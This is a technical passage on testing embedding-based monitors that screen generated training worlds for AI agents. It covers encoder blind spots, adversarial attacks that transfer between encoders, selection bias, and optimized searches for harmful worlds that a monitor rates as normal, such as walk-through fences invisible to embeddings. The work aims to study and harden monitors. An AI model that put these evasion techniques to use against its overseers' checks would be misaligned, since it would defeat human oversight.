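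A limit on pixel changes doesn't separate trivial changes from important ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A classifier trained to keep its answer after any change of that size will still label the digit a 3. If the limit is smaller, harmless changes just beyond it can still change the classifier's answer. No single limit avoids both errors, because pixel distance doesn't match what people consider a meaningful difference.

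Tramèr and colleagues tested this on digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range. When people read an altered digit as a different number, an undefended classifier agreed with them 51% of the time, while five defended classifiers agreed only 8% to 27% of the time. A mathematical proof guaranteed that another classifier would keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change within the limit. The proof was valid, but some permitted changes turned one digit into another. This classifier agreed with people on only 12% of 50 digits that a researcher had edited by hand.

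A limit of 0.4 is about 25 times as large as 4/255. Turning a gauge's 3 into a 5 normally changes some pixels by much more than four levels, so FARE's training doesn't directly require an encoder to ignore that change. But the encoder may also learn to ignore changes larger than those it was trained on. In the experiments on digits, a classifier trained with a limit of 0.2 was already more likely than an undefended one to miss meaningful changes of 0.3 or more.

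In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in larger photographs. They moved a picture of a goose toward a picture of a dog in small steps. From each step they removed the part that would most affect a classifier's confidence in "goose". The final image looked like the dog, but the classifier still labeled it a goose with high confidence. They then blended each starting picture with two such final images and measured the average confidence in the original label. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50, so that network ignored more changes to the image. For DeiT-S, a transformer, the average fell from 0.68 to 0.59, and the final images kept visible traces of the original.

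### Has newer work removed the trade-off?

Newer work on embeddings is more encouraging than the results for classifiers. A classifier can give two images the same label even if their embeddings differ. Tramèr and colleagues note that research on internal layers had found the opposite of the classifier results, with robust networks less likely to give similar internal vectors to images of different things.

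In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues asked people to sort matching images, like those Lukas and colleagues searched for, into 16 categories. When the images were matched at a network's last stages, many looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved recognition more than the other changes Feather and colleagues tried, though a gap remained. The recognizable pictures that Croce and colleagues obtained from robust CLIP are consistent with this improvement.

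Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of an encoder's worst blind spots, where noise has the same embedding as a photograph. There is less reason to expect it to help an encoder detect that an arrow points the wrong way or that a door is closed when it should be open. Published scores for robust encoders on the pairs that Tong and colleagues collected are hard to find. The un²CLIP method addresses such details more directly but did not improve results on orientation.

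### Which errors carry over to another encoder

A held-out encoder is useful only if content that deceives the training encoder tends not to deceive the held-out one. Schlarmann and colleagues made faint pixel changes to photographs to ruin the captions written by one vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, then gave the altered photographs to another, LLaVA. The two models use different language models but the same CLIP image encoder. LLaVA's score on a measure of agreement with human captions fell from 115.5 on the original photographs to 25.5 on the altered ones.

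When LLaVA used the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, its captions for those same photographs scored 115.9. An attack aimed directly at that encoder did work, lowering the score from 109.9 to 31.0. The first attack failed even though the encoder began as a copy of CLIP and gave ordinary images embeddings similar to CLIP's. Pixel patterns found with one encoder's gradients can therefore be too specific to work against a closely related encoder.

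*Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) also reports that ordinary attacks depend heavily on the model they target, but it makes them transfer better to other models by concentrating on features that images share with their captions. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used a large pool of CLIP encoders to search for a single pattern of pixel changes that works on many different images. The patterns they found also misled encoders and vision-language models that were not used in the search. A generator trained against several versions of CLIP might learn patterns that also affect the version a developer held out.

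Blind spots probably transfer between encoders more readily than pixel patterns do. FARE's objective preserves them by design, and the CLIP-type models that Tong and colleagues tested were all weak on orientation and written text. An encoder trained in another way, such as DINOv2, offers more protection. Feather and colleagues' results support this for extreme cases. How well other networks recognized a matched image was a good predictor of how well people recognized it, so much of what a network ignored was specific to that network. A held-out encoder would probably have rejected those images, but a generator that produces only plausible rooms searches a much narrower set of images.

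### Several encoders under direct attack

Holding an encoder out of the training objective protects a monitor more than including it. DreamSim, an image-similarity measure, joins the embeddings of two versions of CLIP and one of DINO. When Croce and colleagues used it in their filter, it caught 95.6% of unaltered explicit images. After an attack that used the gradients of all three encoders, it caught 5.4%, hardly more than the 4.2% for a single ordinary CLIP.

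The researchers got better results by pairing their robust CLIP with an existing detector built on ordinary CLIP. Alone, the robust CLIP caught 82.8% of altered explicit images and the existing detector caught 28.2%. Together they caught 91.0%. The pair also raised more false alarms, as expected from the earlier calculation for two monitors. It correctly passed 89.6% of harmless unaltered images, compared with 92.2% for the robust CLIP alone and 98.2% for the existing detector alone.

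The nearest evidence on training against several measures at once comes from language models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models that scored about equally well on ordinary test data. When they used one of these models to train a language model or choose its answers, scores from the others often differed on whether the answers had improved. Combining the scores of several reward models reduced this problem, and it helped more when the reward models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

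Combining the reward models didn't remove the problem, because they all shared some preferences. For example, language models trained to be helpful drifted toward writing their answers as lists, and none of the reward models penalized this. The reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they are most like several versions of CLIP trained on similar captions. Combining such versions of CLIP would probably help less than combining encoders trained on different data for different purposes.

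### Choosing the best of 100 generators

Even an encoder with independent errors becomes less reliable once a developer uses it to choose among generators. Suppose a developer trains 100 generators. On average 80% of a generator's worlds are sound, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from one generator to the next. A held-out monitor estimates this share for each generator, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of

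√(2² + 4²) = 4.47 points

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning generator's expected score is 80 + 2.51 × 4.47, or 91.2%. But real differences between generators account for only 4/20 of the variance in scores, so on average only a fifth of the winner's 11.2-point lead over the mean is real. Its true share of sound worlds therefore averages 82.2%.

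The choice was still worthwhile, because a generator picked at random would average 80%. But it would be a mistake to report 91.2% as the generator's quality, or to relax other checks because of it. Generating another 100 variants from the chosen generator and scoring them with the same monitor would repeat the problem.

### A held-out test that lasts longer

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, studied how to keep using a held-out sample when each question depends on earlier answers. Their example uses random data in which each label is a coin toss, so there is nothing to learn. An analyst has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, and builds a classifier from about 500 features that happen to correlate with the labels in the same direction in both samples. Each correlation is tiny, but together they give the classifier about 63%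 accuracy on the held-out examples, compared with 50% on new ones.

Their method, Thresholdout, gives the analyst only indirect access to the held-out sample. For each question, it compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out sample. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself noisy, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. In the example with random labels, the analyst would see an accuracy close to 50%. The method can answer a very large number of questions, as long as few of them have answers that differ by more than the threshold.

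A rough calculation shows why the number of failures matters. Suppose a monitor tests generators on a fixed set of 10,000 held-out cases and reports only whether the generator's error rate passes a limit. If the developer chooses 100 tests in advance, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that every measured rate is within 2.0 percentage points of the true one. If each test may depend on all the earlier results, the bound must cover up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and the margin grows to 6.0 points. If no more than five of the 100 results are failures, far fewer sequences are possible, and the margin is 3.5 points. A developer can therefore check often, but should count the failures that lead to changes and replace the held-out cases after a set number of them.

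### Fresh worlds and fresh encoders

Thresholdout protects against errors due to chance in a particular sample, which are a minor problem for someone who can easily generate new worlds. Errors that the encoder makes on every sample are a harder problem. In the example with 100 generators, the monitor's 4-point error could have either cause, and each needs a different remedy.

If the errors came from testing too few worlds, scoring the winner on a new batch would give about 82.2%, the correct value. If they came from the encoder, perhaps because it overrates rooms with clear wall labels, even a new batch of a million worlds would again give about 91.2%. A second encoder with equally large but independent errors would give 82.2% on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first encoder's, it would give 86.7%, which would seem to confirm half of the false gain.

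Developers have a practically unlimited supply of worlds but few encoders with different errors. Updating an encoder during training, as AdvFD does, makes it harder to exploit but doesn't provide an independent measurement. To learn how far to trust an encoder saved for final decisions, a developer would still need some worlds that people or agent tests had checked for soundness without using embeddings.

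## Testing a world monitor with a generator optimized to find its errors

Before training a generator against a monitor, a developer can test the monitor with a separate generator that searches for consequential worlds the monitor rates as typical. This is safer than waiting for the generator in training to expose the monitor's weaknesses, as image generators did unintentionally in what Gao and colleagues call Fréchet hacking. The worlds found this way are for testing only, and they give the developer an idea of how bad a world can be without raising an alarm.

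Engineers who test self-driving cars and similar systems call this kind of search falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how often failures occur. Finding a bad world proves that the weakness exists but doesn't show how common such worlds are.

### How the test would work

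Let d(w) be the distance between world w's embedding and those of normal worlds, and let c(w) be the world's consequence, measured without the encoder. With a budget of B worlds and a distance limit ε, the test reports

C(ε, B) = max c(w) over the worlds tried with d(w) ≤ ε

The developer repeats this for several distance limits. Since distances depend on the encoder, it helps to set each limit by the share of normal worlds that fall within it.

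Suppose c(w) is the number of percentage points an agent loses on trusted tests after training in w and close variants of it. The results might look like the invented numbers in the table below. For the last column, the developer takes the worlds from the optimized search, discards any that a held-out monitor flags, and reports the worst one left.

| Normal worlds within the limit | Random search | Optimized search | Optimized search, after the held-out monitor |
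|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| 99% | 10 | 15 | 9 |

With the strictest limit, random search finds almost no loss but the optimized search finds a loss of 12 points, so random search alone would miss the monitor's weakness. With the loosest limit, random search finds a loss of 10 points, so the monitor is weak even without optimization.

The last column probably overstates the held-out monitor's performance, because the search could not adapt to that monitor. If developers plan to train against both monitors, they need a new search against both. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) similarly optimizes a new attack for each encoder it compares, and scores the results with models fitted on separate data and used only for evaluation.

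The budget should count agent attempts as well as worlds, since the attempts may cost more than the worlds. At Agent World Model's price of about 57 cents per world, 10,000 worlds would cost about $5,700, excluding agent attempts. Random search should get the same budget as the optimized generator.

### Measuring consequence without the encoder

The search will exploit errors in the consequence measure as readily as errors in the monitor. If a language model scores how harmful each world is, the world with the highest score may be one that the model scored incorrectly. A developer can use a fast measure during the search and then check the highest-scoring worlds with a method the search never used, such as inspecting them by hand or training new agents in them and testing those agents with a trusted checker.

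*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate an action's consequences from a scene's appearance. It uses simulated scenes in sets of three, with the same objects in each set. In the safe scene, a robot can clear an object from a desk without harm. In the trap scene, that object supports something heavy, which falls when the robot removes the support. In the control scene, the heavy object stands beside the support, so the arrangement looks about as unusual as in the trap scene, but nothing falls. Across five robot policies and two world models, the robot caused the hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes and in at most 1.4% of control scenes.

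Before accepting a set, the researchers ran the trap scene for 30 seconds without the robot to make sure nothing fell by itself. They then checked that the same actions caused harm only in the trap scene. Five volunteers also had to agree that the layouts were plausible.

Liu and colleagues' sets of three scenes (safe, trap and control) would work well for testing an embedding monitor, though they did not test one. If the trap and control scenes lie equally far from the safe scene, the monitor is responding to the rearrangement and not to the hazard. A test with only safe and trap scenes would miss this and wrongly conclude that the monitor detects danger.

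Worlds written as code can be checked in a different way. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) calculates the best achievable score for a problem before generating the environment's code. Where possible, it then runs reference policies through the finished environment and compares their scores with the values it calculated in advance. Like most of the behavior-based measures discussed earlier, this check needs no embeddings.

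### Q-DEG's search for scenes where robots fail

Q-DEG is the closest existing search over whole scenes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues designed it in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) to find simulated scenes where a robot policy fails, and then to improve the policy using the policy's successful attempts in those scenes. The policy sees camera images, reads an instruction such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", and moves a robot arm.

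Twenty-five numbers describe each scene. They set the positions of the objects, camera and light, the camera's angle, and the colors of the background and reflections. If a proposed scene no longer fits the instruction, perhaps because the bowl is far from the plate, a repair program moves the objects as little as possible to make it fit.

The policy attempts each scene four times, and the scene's score is the share of failures. A scene where all four attempts fail scores zero, because it may be impossible and provides no success to learn from. Q-DEG also records the policy's internal activity at the start of each attempt, reduces it to two numbers, and uses them to place the scene on a grid. The search tries to maximize

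the sum over grid squares of the highest failure rate found in each square

Twenty near-copies of one failure count only once if they land in the same square of the grid. An optimizer called CMA-ES draws scenes from a bell curve over the 25 numbers that define them, and gradually shifts the curve toward scenes that improve the grid.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random search near the standard scene and with plain CMA-ES, which was rewarded only for failures. Each method had 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 scenes. All three found hundreds of scenes where the policy sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Plain CMA-ES generally found about as many as Q-DEG, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found more than either alternative for π0.5, a policy that rarely failed near the standard scene. Q-DEG's scenes were also more varied when measured with DINOv2, which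 the search did not use.

The researchers then fine-tuned three policies on successful attempts from each search. The table gives average success rates, in percent, over the standard tasks and new scenes from all three searches.

| Policy | Before | After random search | After plain CMA-ES | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.17 | 49.44 | 45.52 | 56.07 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.35 | 70.10 | 64.83 | 79.21 |
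| π0.5 | 67.20 | 68.70 | 79.14 | 80.88 |

Q-DEG performed best each time, while plain optimization did worse than random search for two of the three policies. Finding the same failure repeatedly is evidently of limited use, and the same would be true when searching for a monitor's errors.

The comparison also depends on how the random search draws its scenes. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, they found an average of 0, 29 and 179 usable scenes for the three policies, because the policies failed every attempt in most of the other scenes. A developer testing a monitor should draw at least one random sample from the generator as it normally runs. Otherwise, the optimized search may look effective only because the random search was poor.

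Four attempts per scene is also a small sample when the developer reports only the worst result. If the true failure rate is 5% in each of 800 scenes, there is still a 32% chance that the policy will fail at least three of four attempts in at least one scene, which would suggest a failure rate of 75% or more. The developer should therefore run fresh attempts in the worst worlds before reporting them.

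### From testing a policy to testing a monitor

Q-DEG tests the policy. A robot may fail when a bowl is near the edge of the table under dim light, but the task is fair and might be good training. To test a monitor, Q-DEG would have to search for worlds that teach the robot the wrong behavior or reward the wrong result.

It would also need a limit on distance from normal worlds under the monitor's encoder. Q-DEG has no such limit and counts larger DINOv2 distances between scenes as a success. The 25 numbers would have to cover faults that matter, such as whether a surface blocks movement or whether the checker accepts incomplete work. The repair program would need to remove nonsense but leave those faults in place. The grid could stay, perhaps with squares for different kinds of fault, so one easy weakness doesn't use up the whole budget.

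Driving researchers already search for harmful scenes that still look typical. *SaFeR* (2026) seeks traffic scenes with a high risk of collision that stay close to a learned model of realistic driving and that a competent driver could still handle. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, similarly restricted their tests to inputs that a learned validator accepted. Both methods assume that the learned model of what is normal is correct, whereas a monitor test would look for that model's mistakes. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) checked such validators by comparing their decisions with human judgments of the same generated inputs.

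Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, went further and used a monitor's own errors to guide the search. Their monitor reads the messages that pass between parts of a self-driving system and predicts whether the car will crash within three seconds. The simulator records actual crashes, which the monitor cannot access when it makes its predictions. A scenario's score is the average of

|predicted risk − actual outcome|

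where the outcome is 1 if a crash follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. The search concentrates on areas where these errors are large or vary a lot between similar scenarios, and it regularly retrains the monitor on what it finds.

The researchers compared this method with uniform random sampling and with a search for crashes, giving each six hours. They then tested the retrained monitors on dangerous moments that the original monitor had missed, setting the alarm thresholds to give a false alarm rate of about 5%.

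| Source of the new training data | Highway: missed moments now caught | Intersection: missed moments now caught |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Search for crashes | 12.9% | 30.2% |
| Search for the monitor's errors | 31.2% | 47.9% |

Searching for crashes did no better than random sampling. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a search can keep returning to known dangerous situations without addressing the monitor's weaknesses. A search that maximized consequence without considering the monitor's rating could waste effort in the same way.

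EvoEye differs from the proposed test in that its monitor is a small network trained to predict crashes rather than a pretrained encoder that measures typicality. Its score also counts false alarms, and its results show how much the monitor improved rather than the worst miss at each distance.

### A fence that blocks nothing

Some faults are easy to plant but hard to detect. *WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 213 tasks set in 13 explorable 3D worlds, including a house, a subway and a medieval village. In each task, an AI agent had to find one planted fault. The agent received a description of the scene, the kind of fault to look for and a worked example. It could take up to 40 actions, such as walking, turning, touching an object or waiting. People did the same tasks with a ten-minute limit. The table compares their results with those of the best agent, GPT-6 Astra.

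| Kind of fault | Found by people | Found by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Static physics, such as floating sacks | 89.8% | 59.3% |
| Interactive physics, such as walls an agent can walk through | 81.3% | 29.3% |
| Inconsistency between positions or viewpoints | 76.3% | 45.1% |
| Unexplained changes over time | 78.1% | 12.5% |
| Objects that don't suit their setting or purpose | 88.6% | 68.2% |
| All faults | 83.4% | 42.3% |

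Two other agents also reached 12.5% on changes over time, and none did better. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. These agents did best when a single view often sufficed and worst when they had to compare observations made at different times.

Some faults can be detected only through interaction. From the road, a fence that an agent can walk through looks exactly like a solid one, so the images and their embeddings are identical under any encoder. In one example from the benchmark, the auditor faces an intact wire fence, walks three meters straight ahead, turns, and finds the fence behind it. Each frame could come from a fault-free world, and only the frames together with the movement prove that the auditor passed through the fence. If the monitor uses only views from the road, a generator could therefore add this fault without changing the embeddings. An agent trained in that world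 could learn to take shortcuts through barriers.

An auditor that explores the world can still miss faults if it doesn't know what to test. GPT-6 Astra came near the fault and faced it in 91.1% of tasks, but people who watched the recordings judged that it had revealed the fault in only 68.1%. It correctly reported 62.1% of the faults it had revealed, so both exploration and recognition limited its score.

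Jiang and colleagues also had a small game-playing model explore the worlds and gave its recordings to the same language models to analyze. Success rates ranged from 6.6% to 17.4%. A monitor that embeds recorded frames has a similar limitation, because it can't return to the world to test something it saw, such as by pushing on a fence.

The benchmark is easier than a real audit because it gives agents a worked example and a hint about the kind of fault. When Jiang and colleagues removed both, the success rate of another agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 33.3% to 15.9% on the 126 tasks in this comparison. Every task also contained a fault, and the benchmark didn't penalize extra reports, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would raise false alarms in a world without faults.

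Planted faults would still be useful in a monitor test. Before the search, a developer could check that the consequence measure detects them and record how far each one moves the embedding.

### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to have optimized a world generator against an embedding-based auditor while measuring consequences independently, but the parts exist separately. Q-DEG searches over scenes, EvoEye searches for a monitor's errors, and EnvTrap measures harm with matched controls.

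*DMT-Attack* (2026) comes close because it reports both harm and typicality. It searches for surface textures that make robot policies fail. An anomaly detector built on frozen CLIP flagged 45% of the resulting scenes. But the paper mainly tests robot policies, and it doesn't report the worst consequence at each embedding distance or what agents would learn from training in those scenes.

### What a failed search proves

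The worst world a search finds gives a lower bound on the monitor's weakness, provided that fresh measurements confirm the world's effect on the agent. If that world lowers an agent's score by 12 points, the true worst case is a drop of at least 12. When a search finds no drop larger than 1 point, the true worst case could still be 50, because the result shows only that this search, with this budget, didn't find a worse world.

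Searches also miss faults for reasons unrelated to the monitor. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure. A rare fault may also leave no sign in similar worlds. If one world in 10 million contains such a fault, a search that tries 100,000 worlds has about a 1% chance of finding it. A generator that later produces 10 million worlds would produce one with the fault on average.

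Running the search with budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 worlds would help show whether more searching would find worse consequences. If the severity of the worst one found is still rising at the largest budget, it probably would. If the severity has levelled off, that is more reassuring, but the search could be stuck.

Planted faults help estimate how much a clean result lowers the chance of a fault. Suppose a world has a 50% chance of containing a fault that changes over time, and an auditor never reports a fault in a sound world. If the auditor finds 12.5% of such faults, as the best agents did in WorldAuditBench, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only to 47%. At the human rate of 78.1%, it lowers the chance to 18%. A developer can evaluate an optimized search the same way by hiding known weaknesses in the monitor and counting how many the search finds. However, people can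 plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and the search may be worse at finding others.

Unlike an optimized search, random sampling can put an upper bound on how common the harmful worlds missed by the monitor are, as in the earlier calculation with random trajectories. But it doesn't bound how bad one of those worlds could be.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine the two approaches to estimate how often a control system fails. They first search for a region where failures concentrate, then draw a share α of their samples from that region and the rest from the normal distribution. Each failure w counts with a weight of

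P(w) / (αS(w) + (1 − α)P(w))

where P is the normal distribution and S is the distribution used to sample the region. The weight corrects for oversampling the region and can't exceed 1/(1 − α).

Suppose the region contains 0.1% of a generator's normal worlds, and the monitor misses harmful faults in a fifth of those. A thousand ordinary samples would contain 0.2 missed faults on average. If half the samples came from the region, they would contain about 100, each with a weight of about 0.002. Adding the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 0.02%. The method requires the developer to calculate how likely the generator is to produce each world, which may be difficult for neural worlds.

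Like the bound from random trajectories, this bound applies only to the distribution the developer sampled. So the developer has to sample again after each substantial change to the generator, and search again whenever the generator gains new ways to build worlds.
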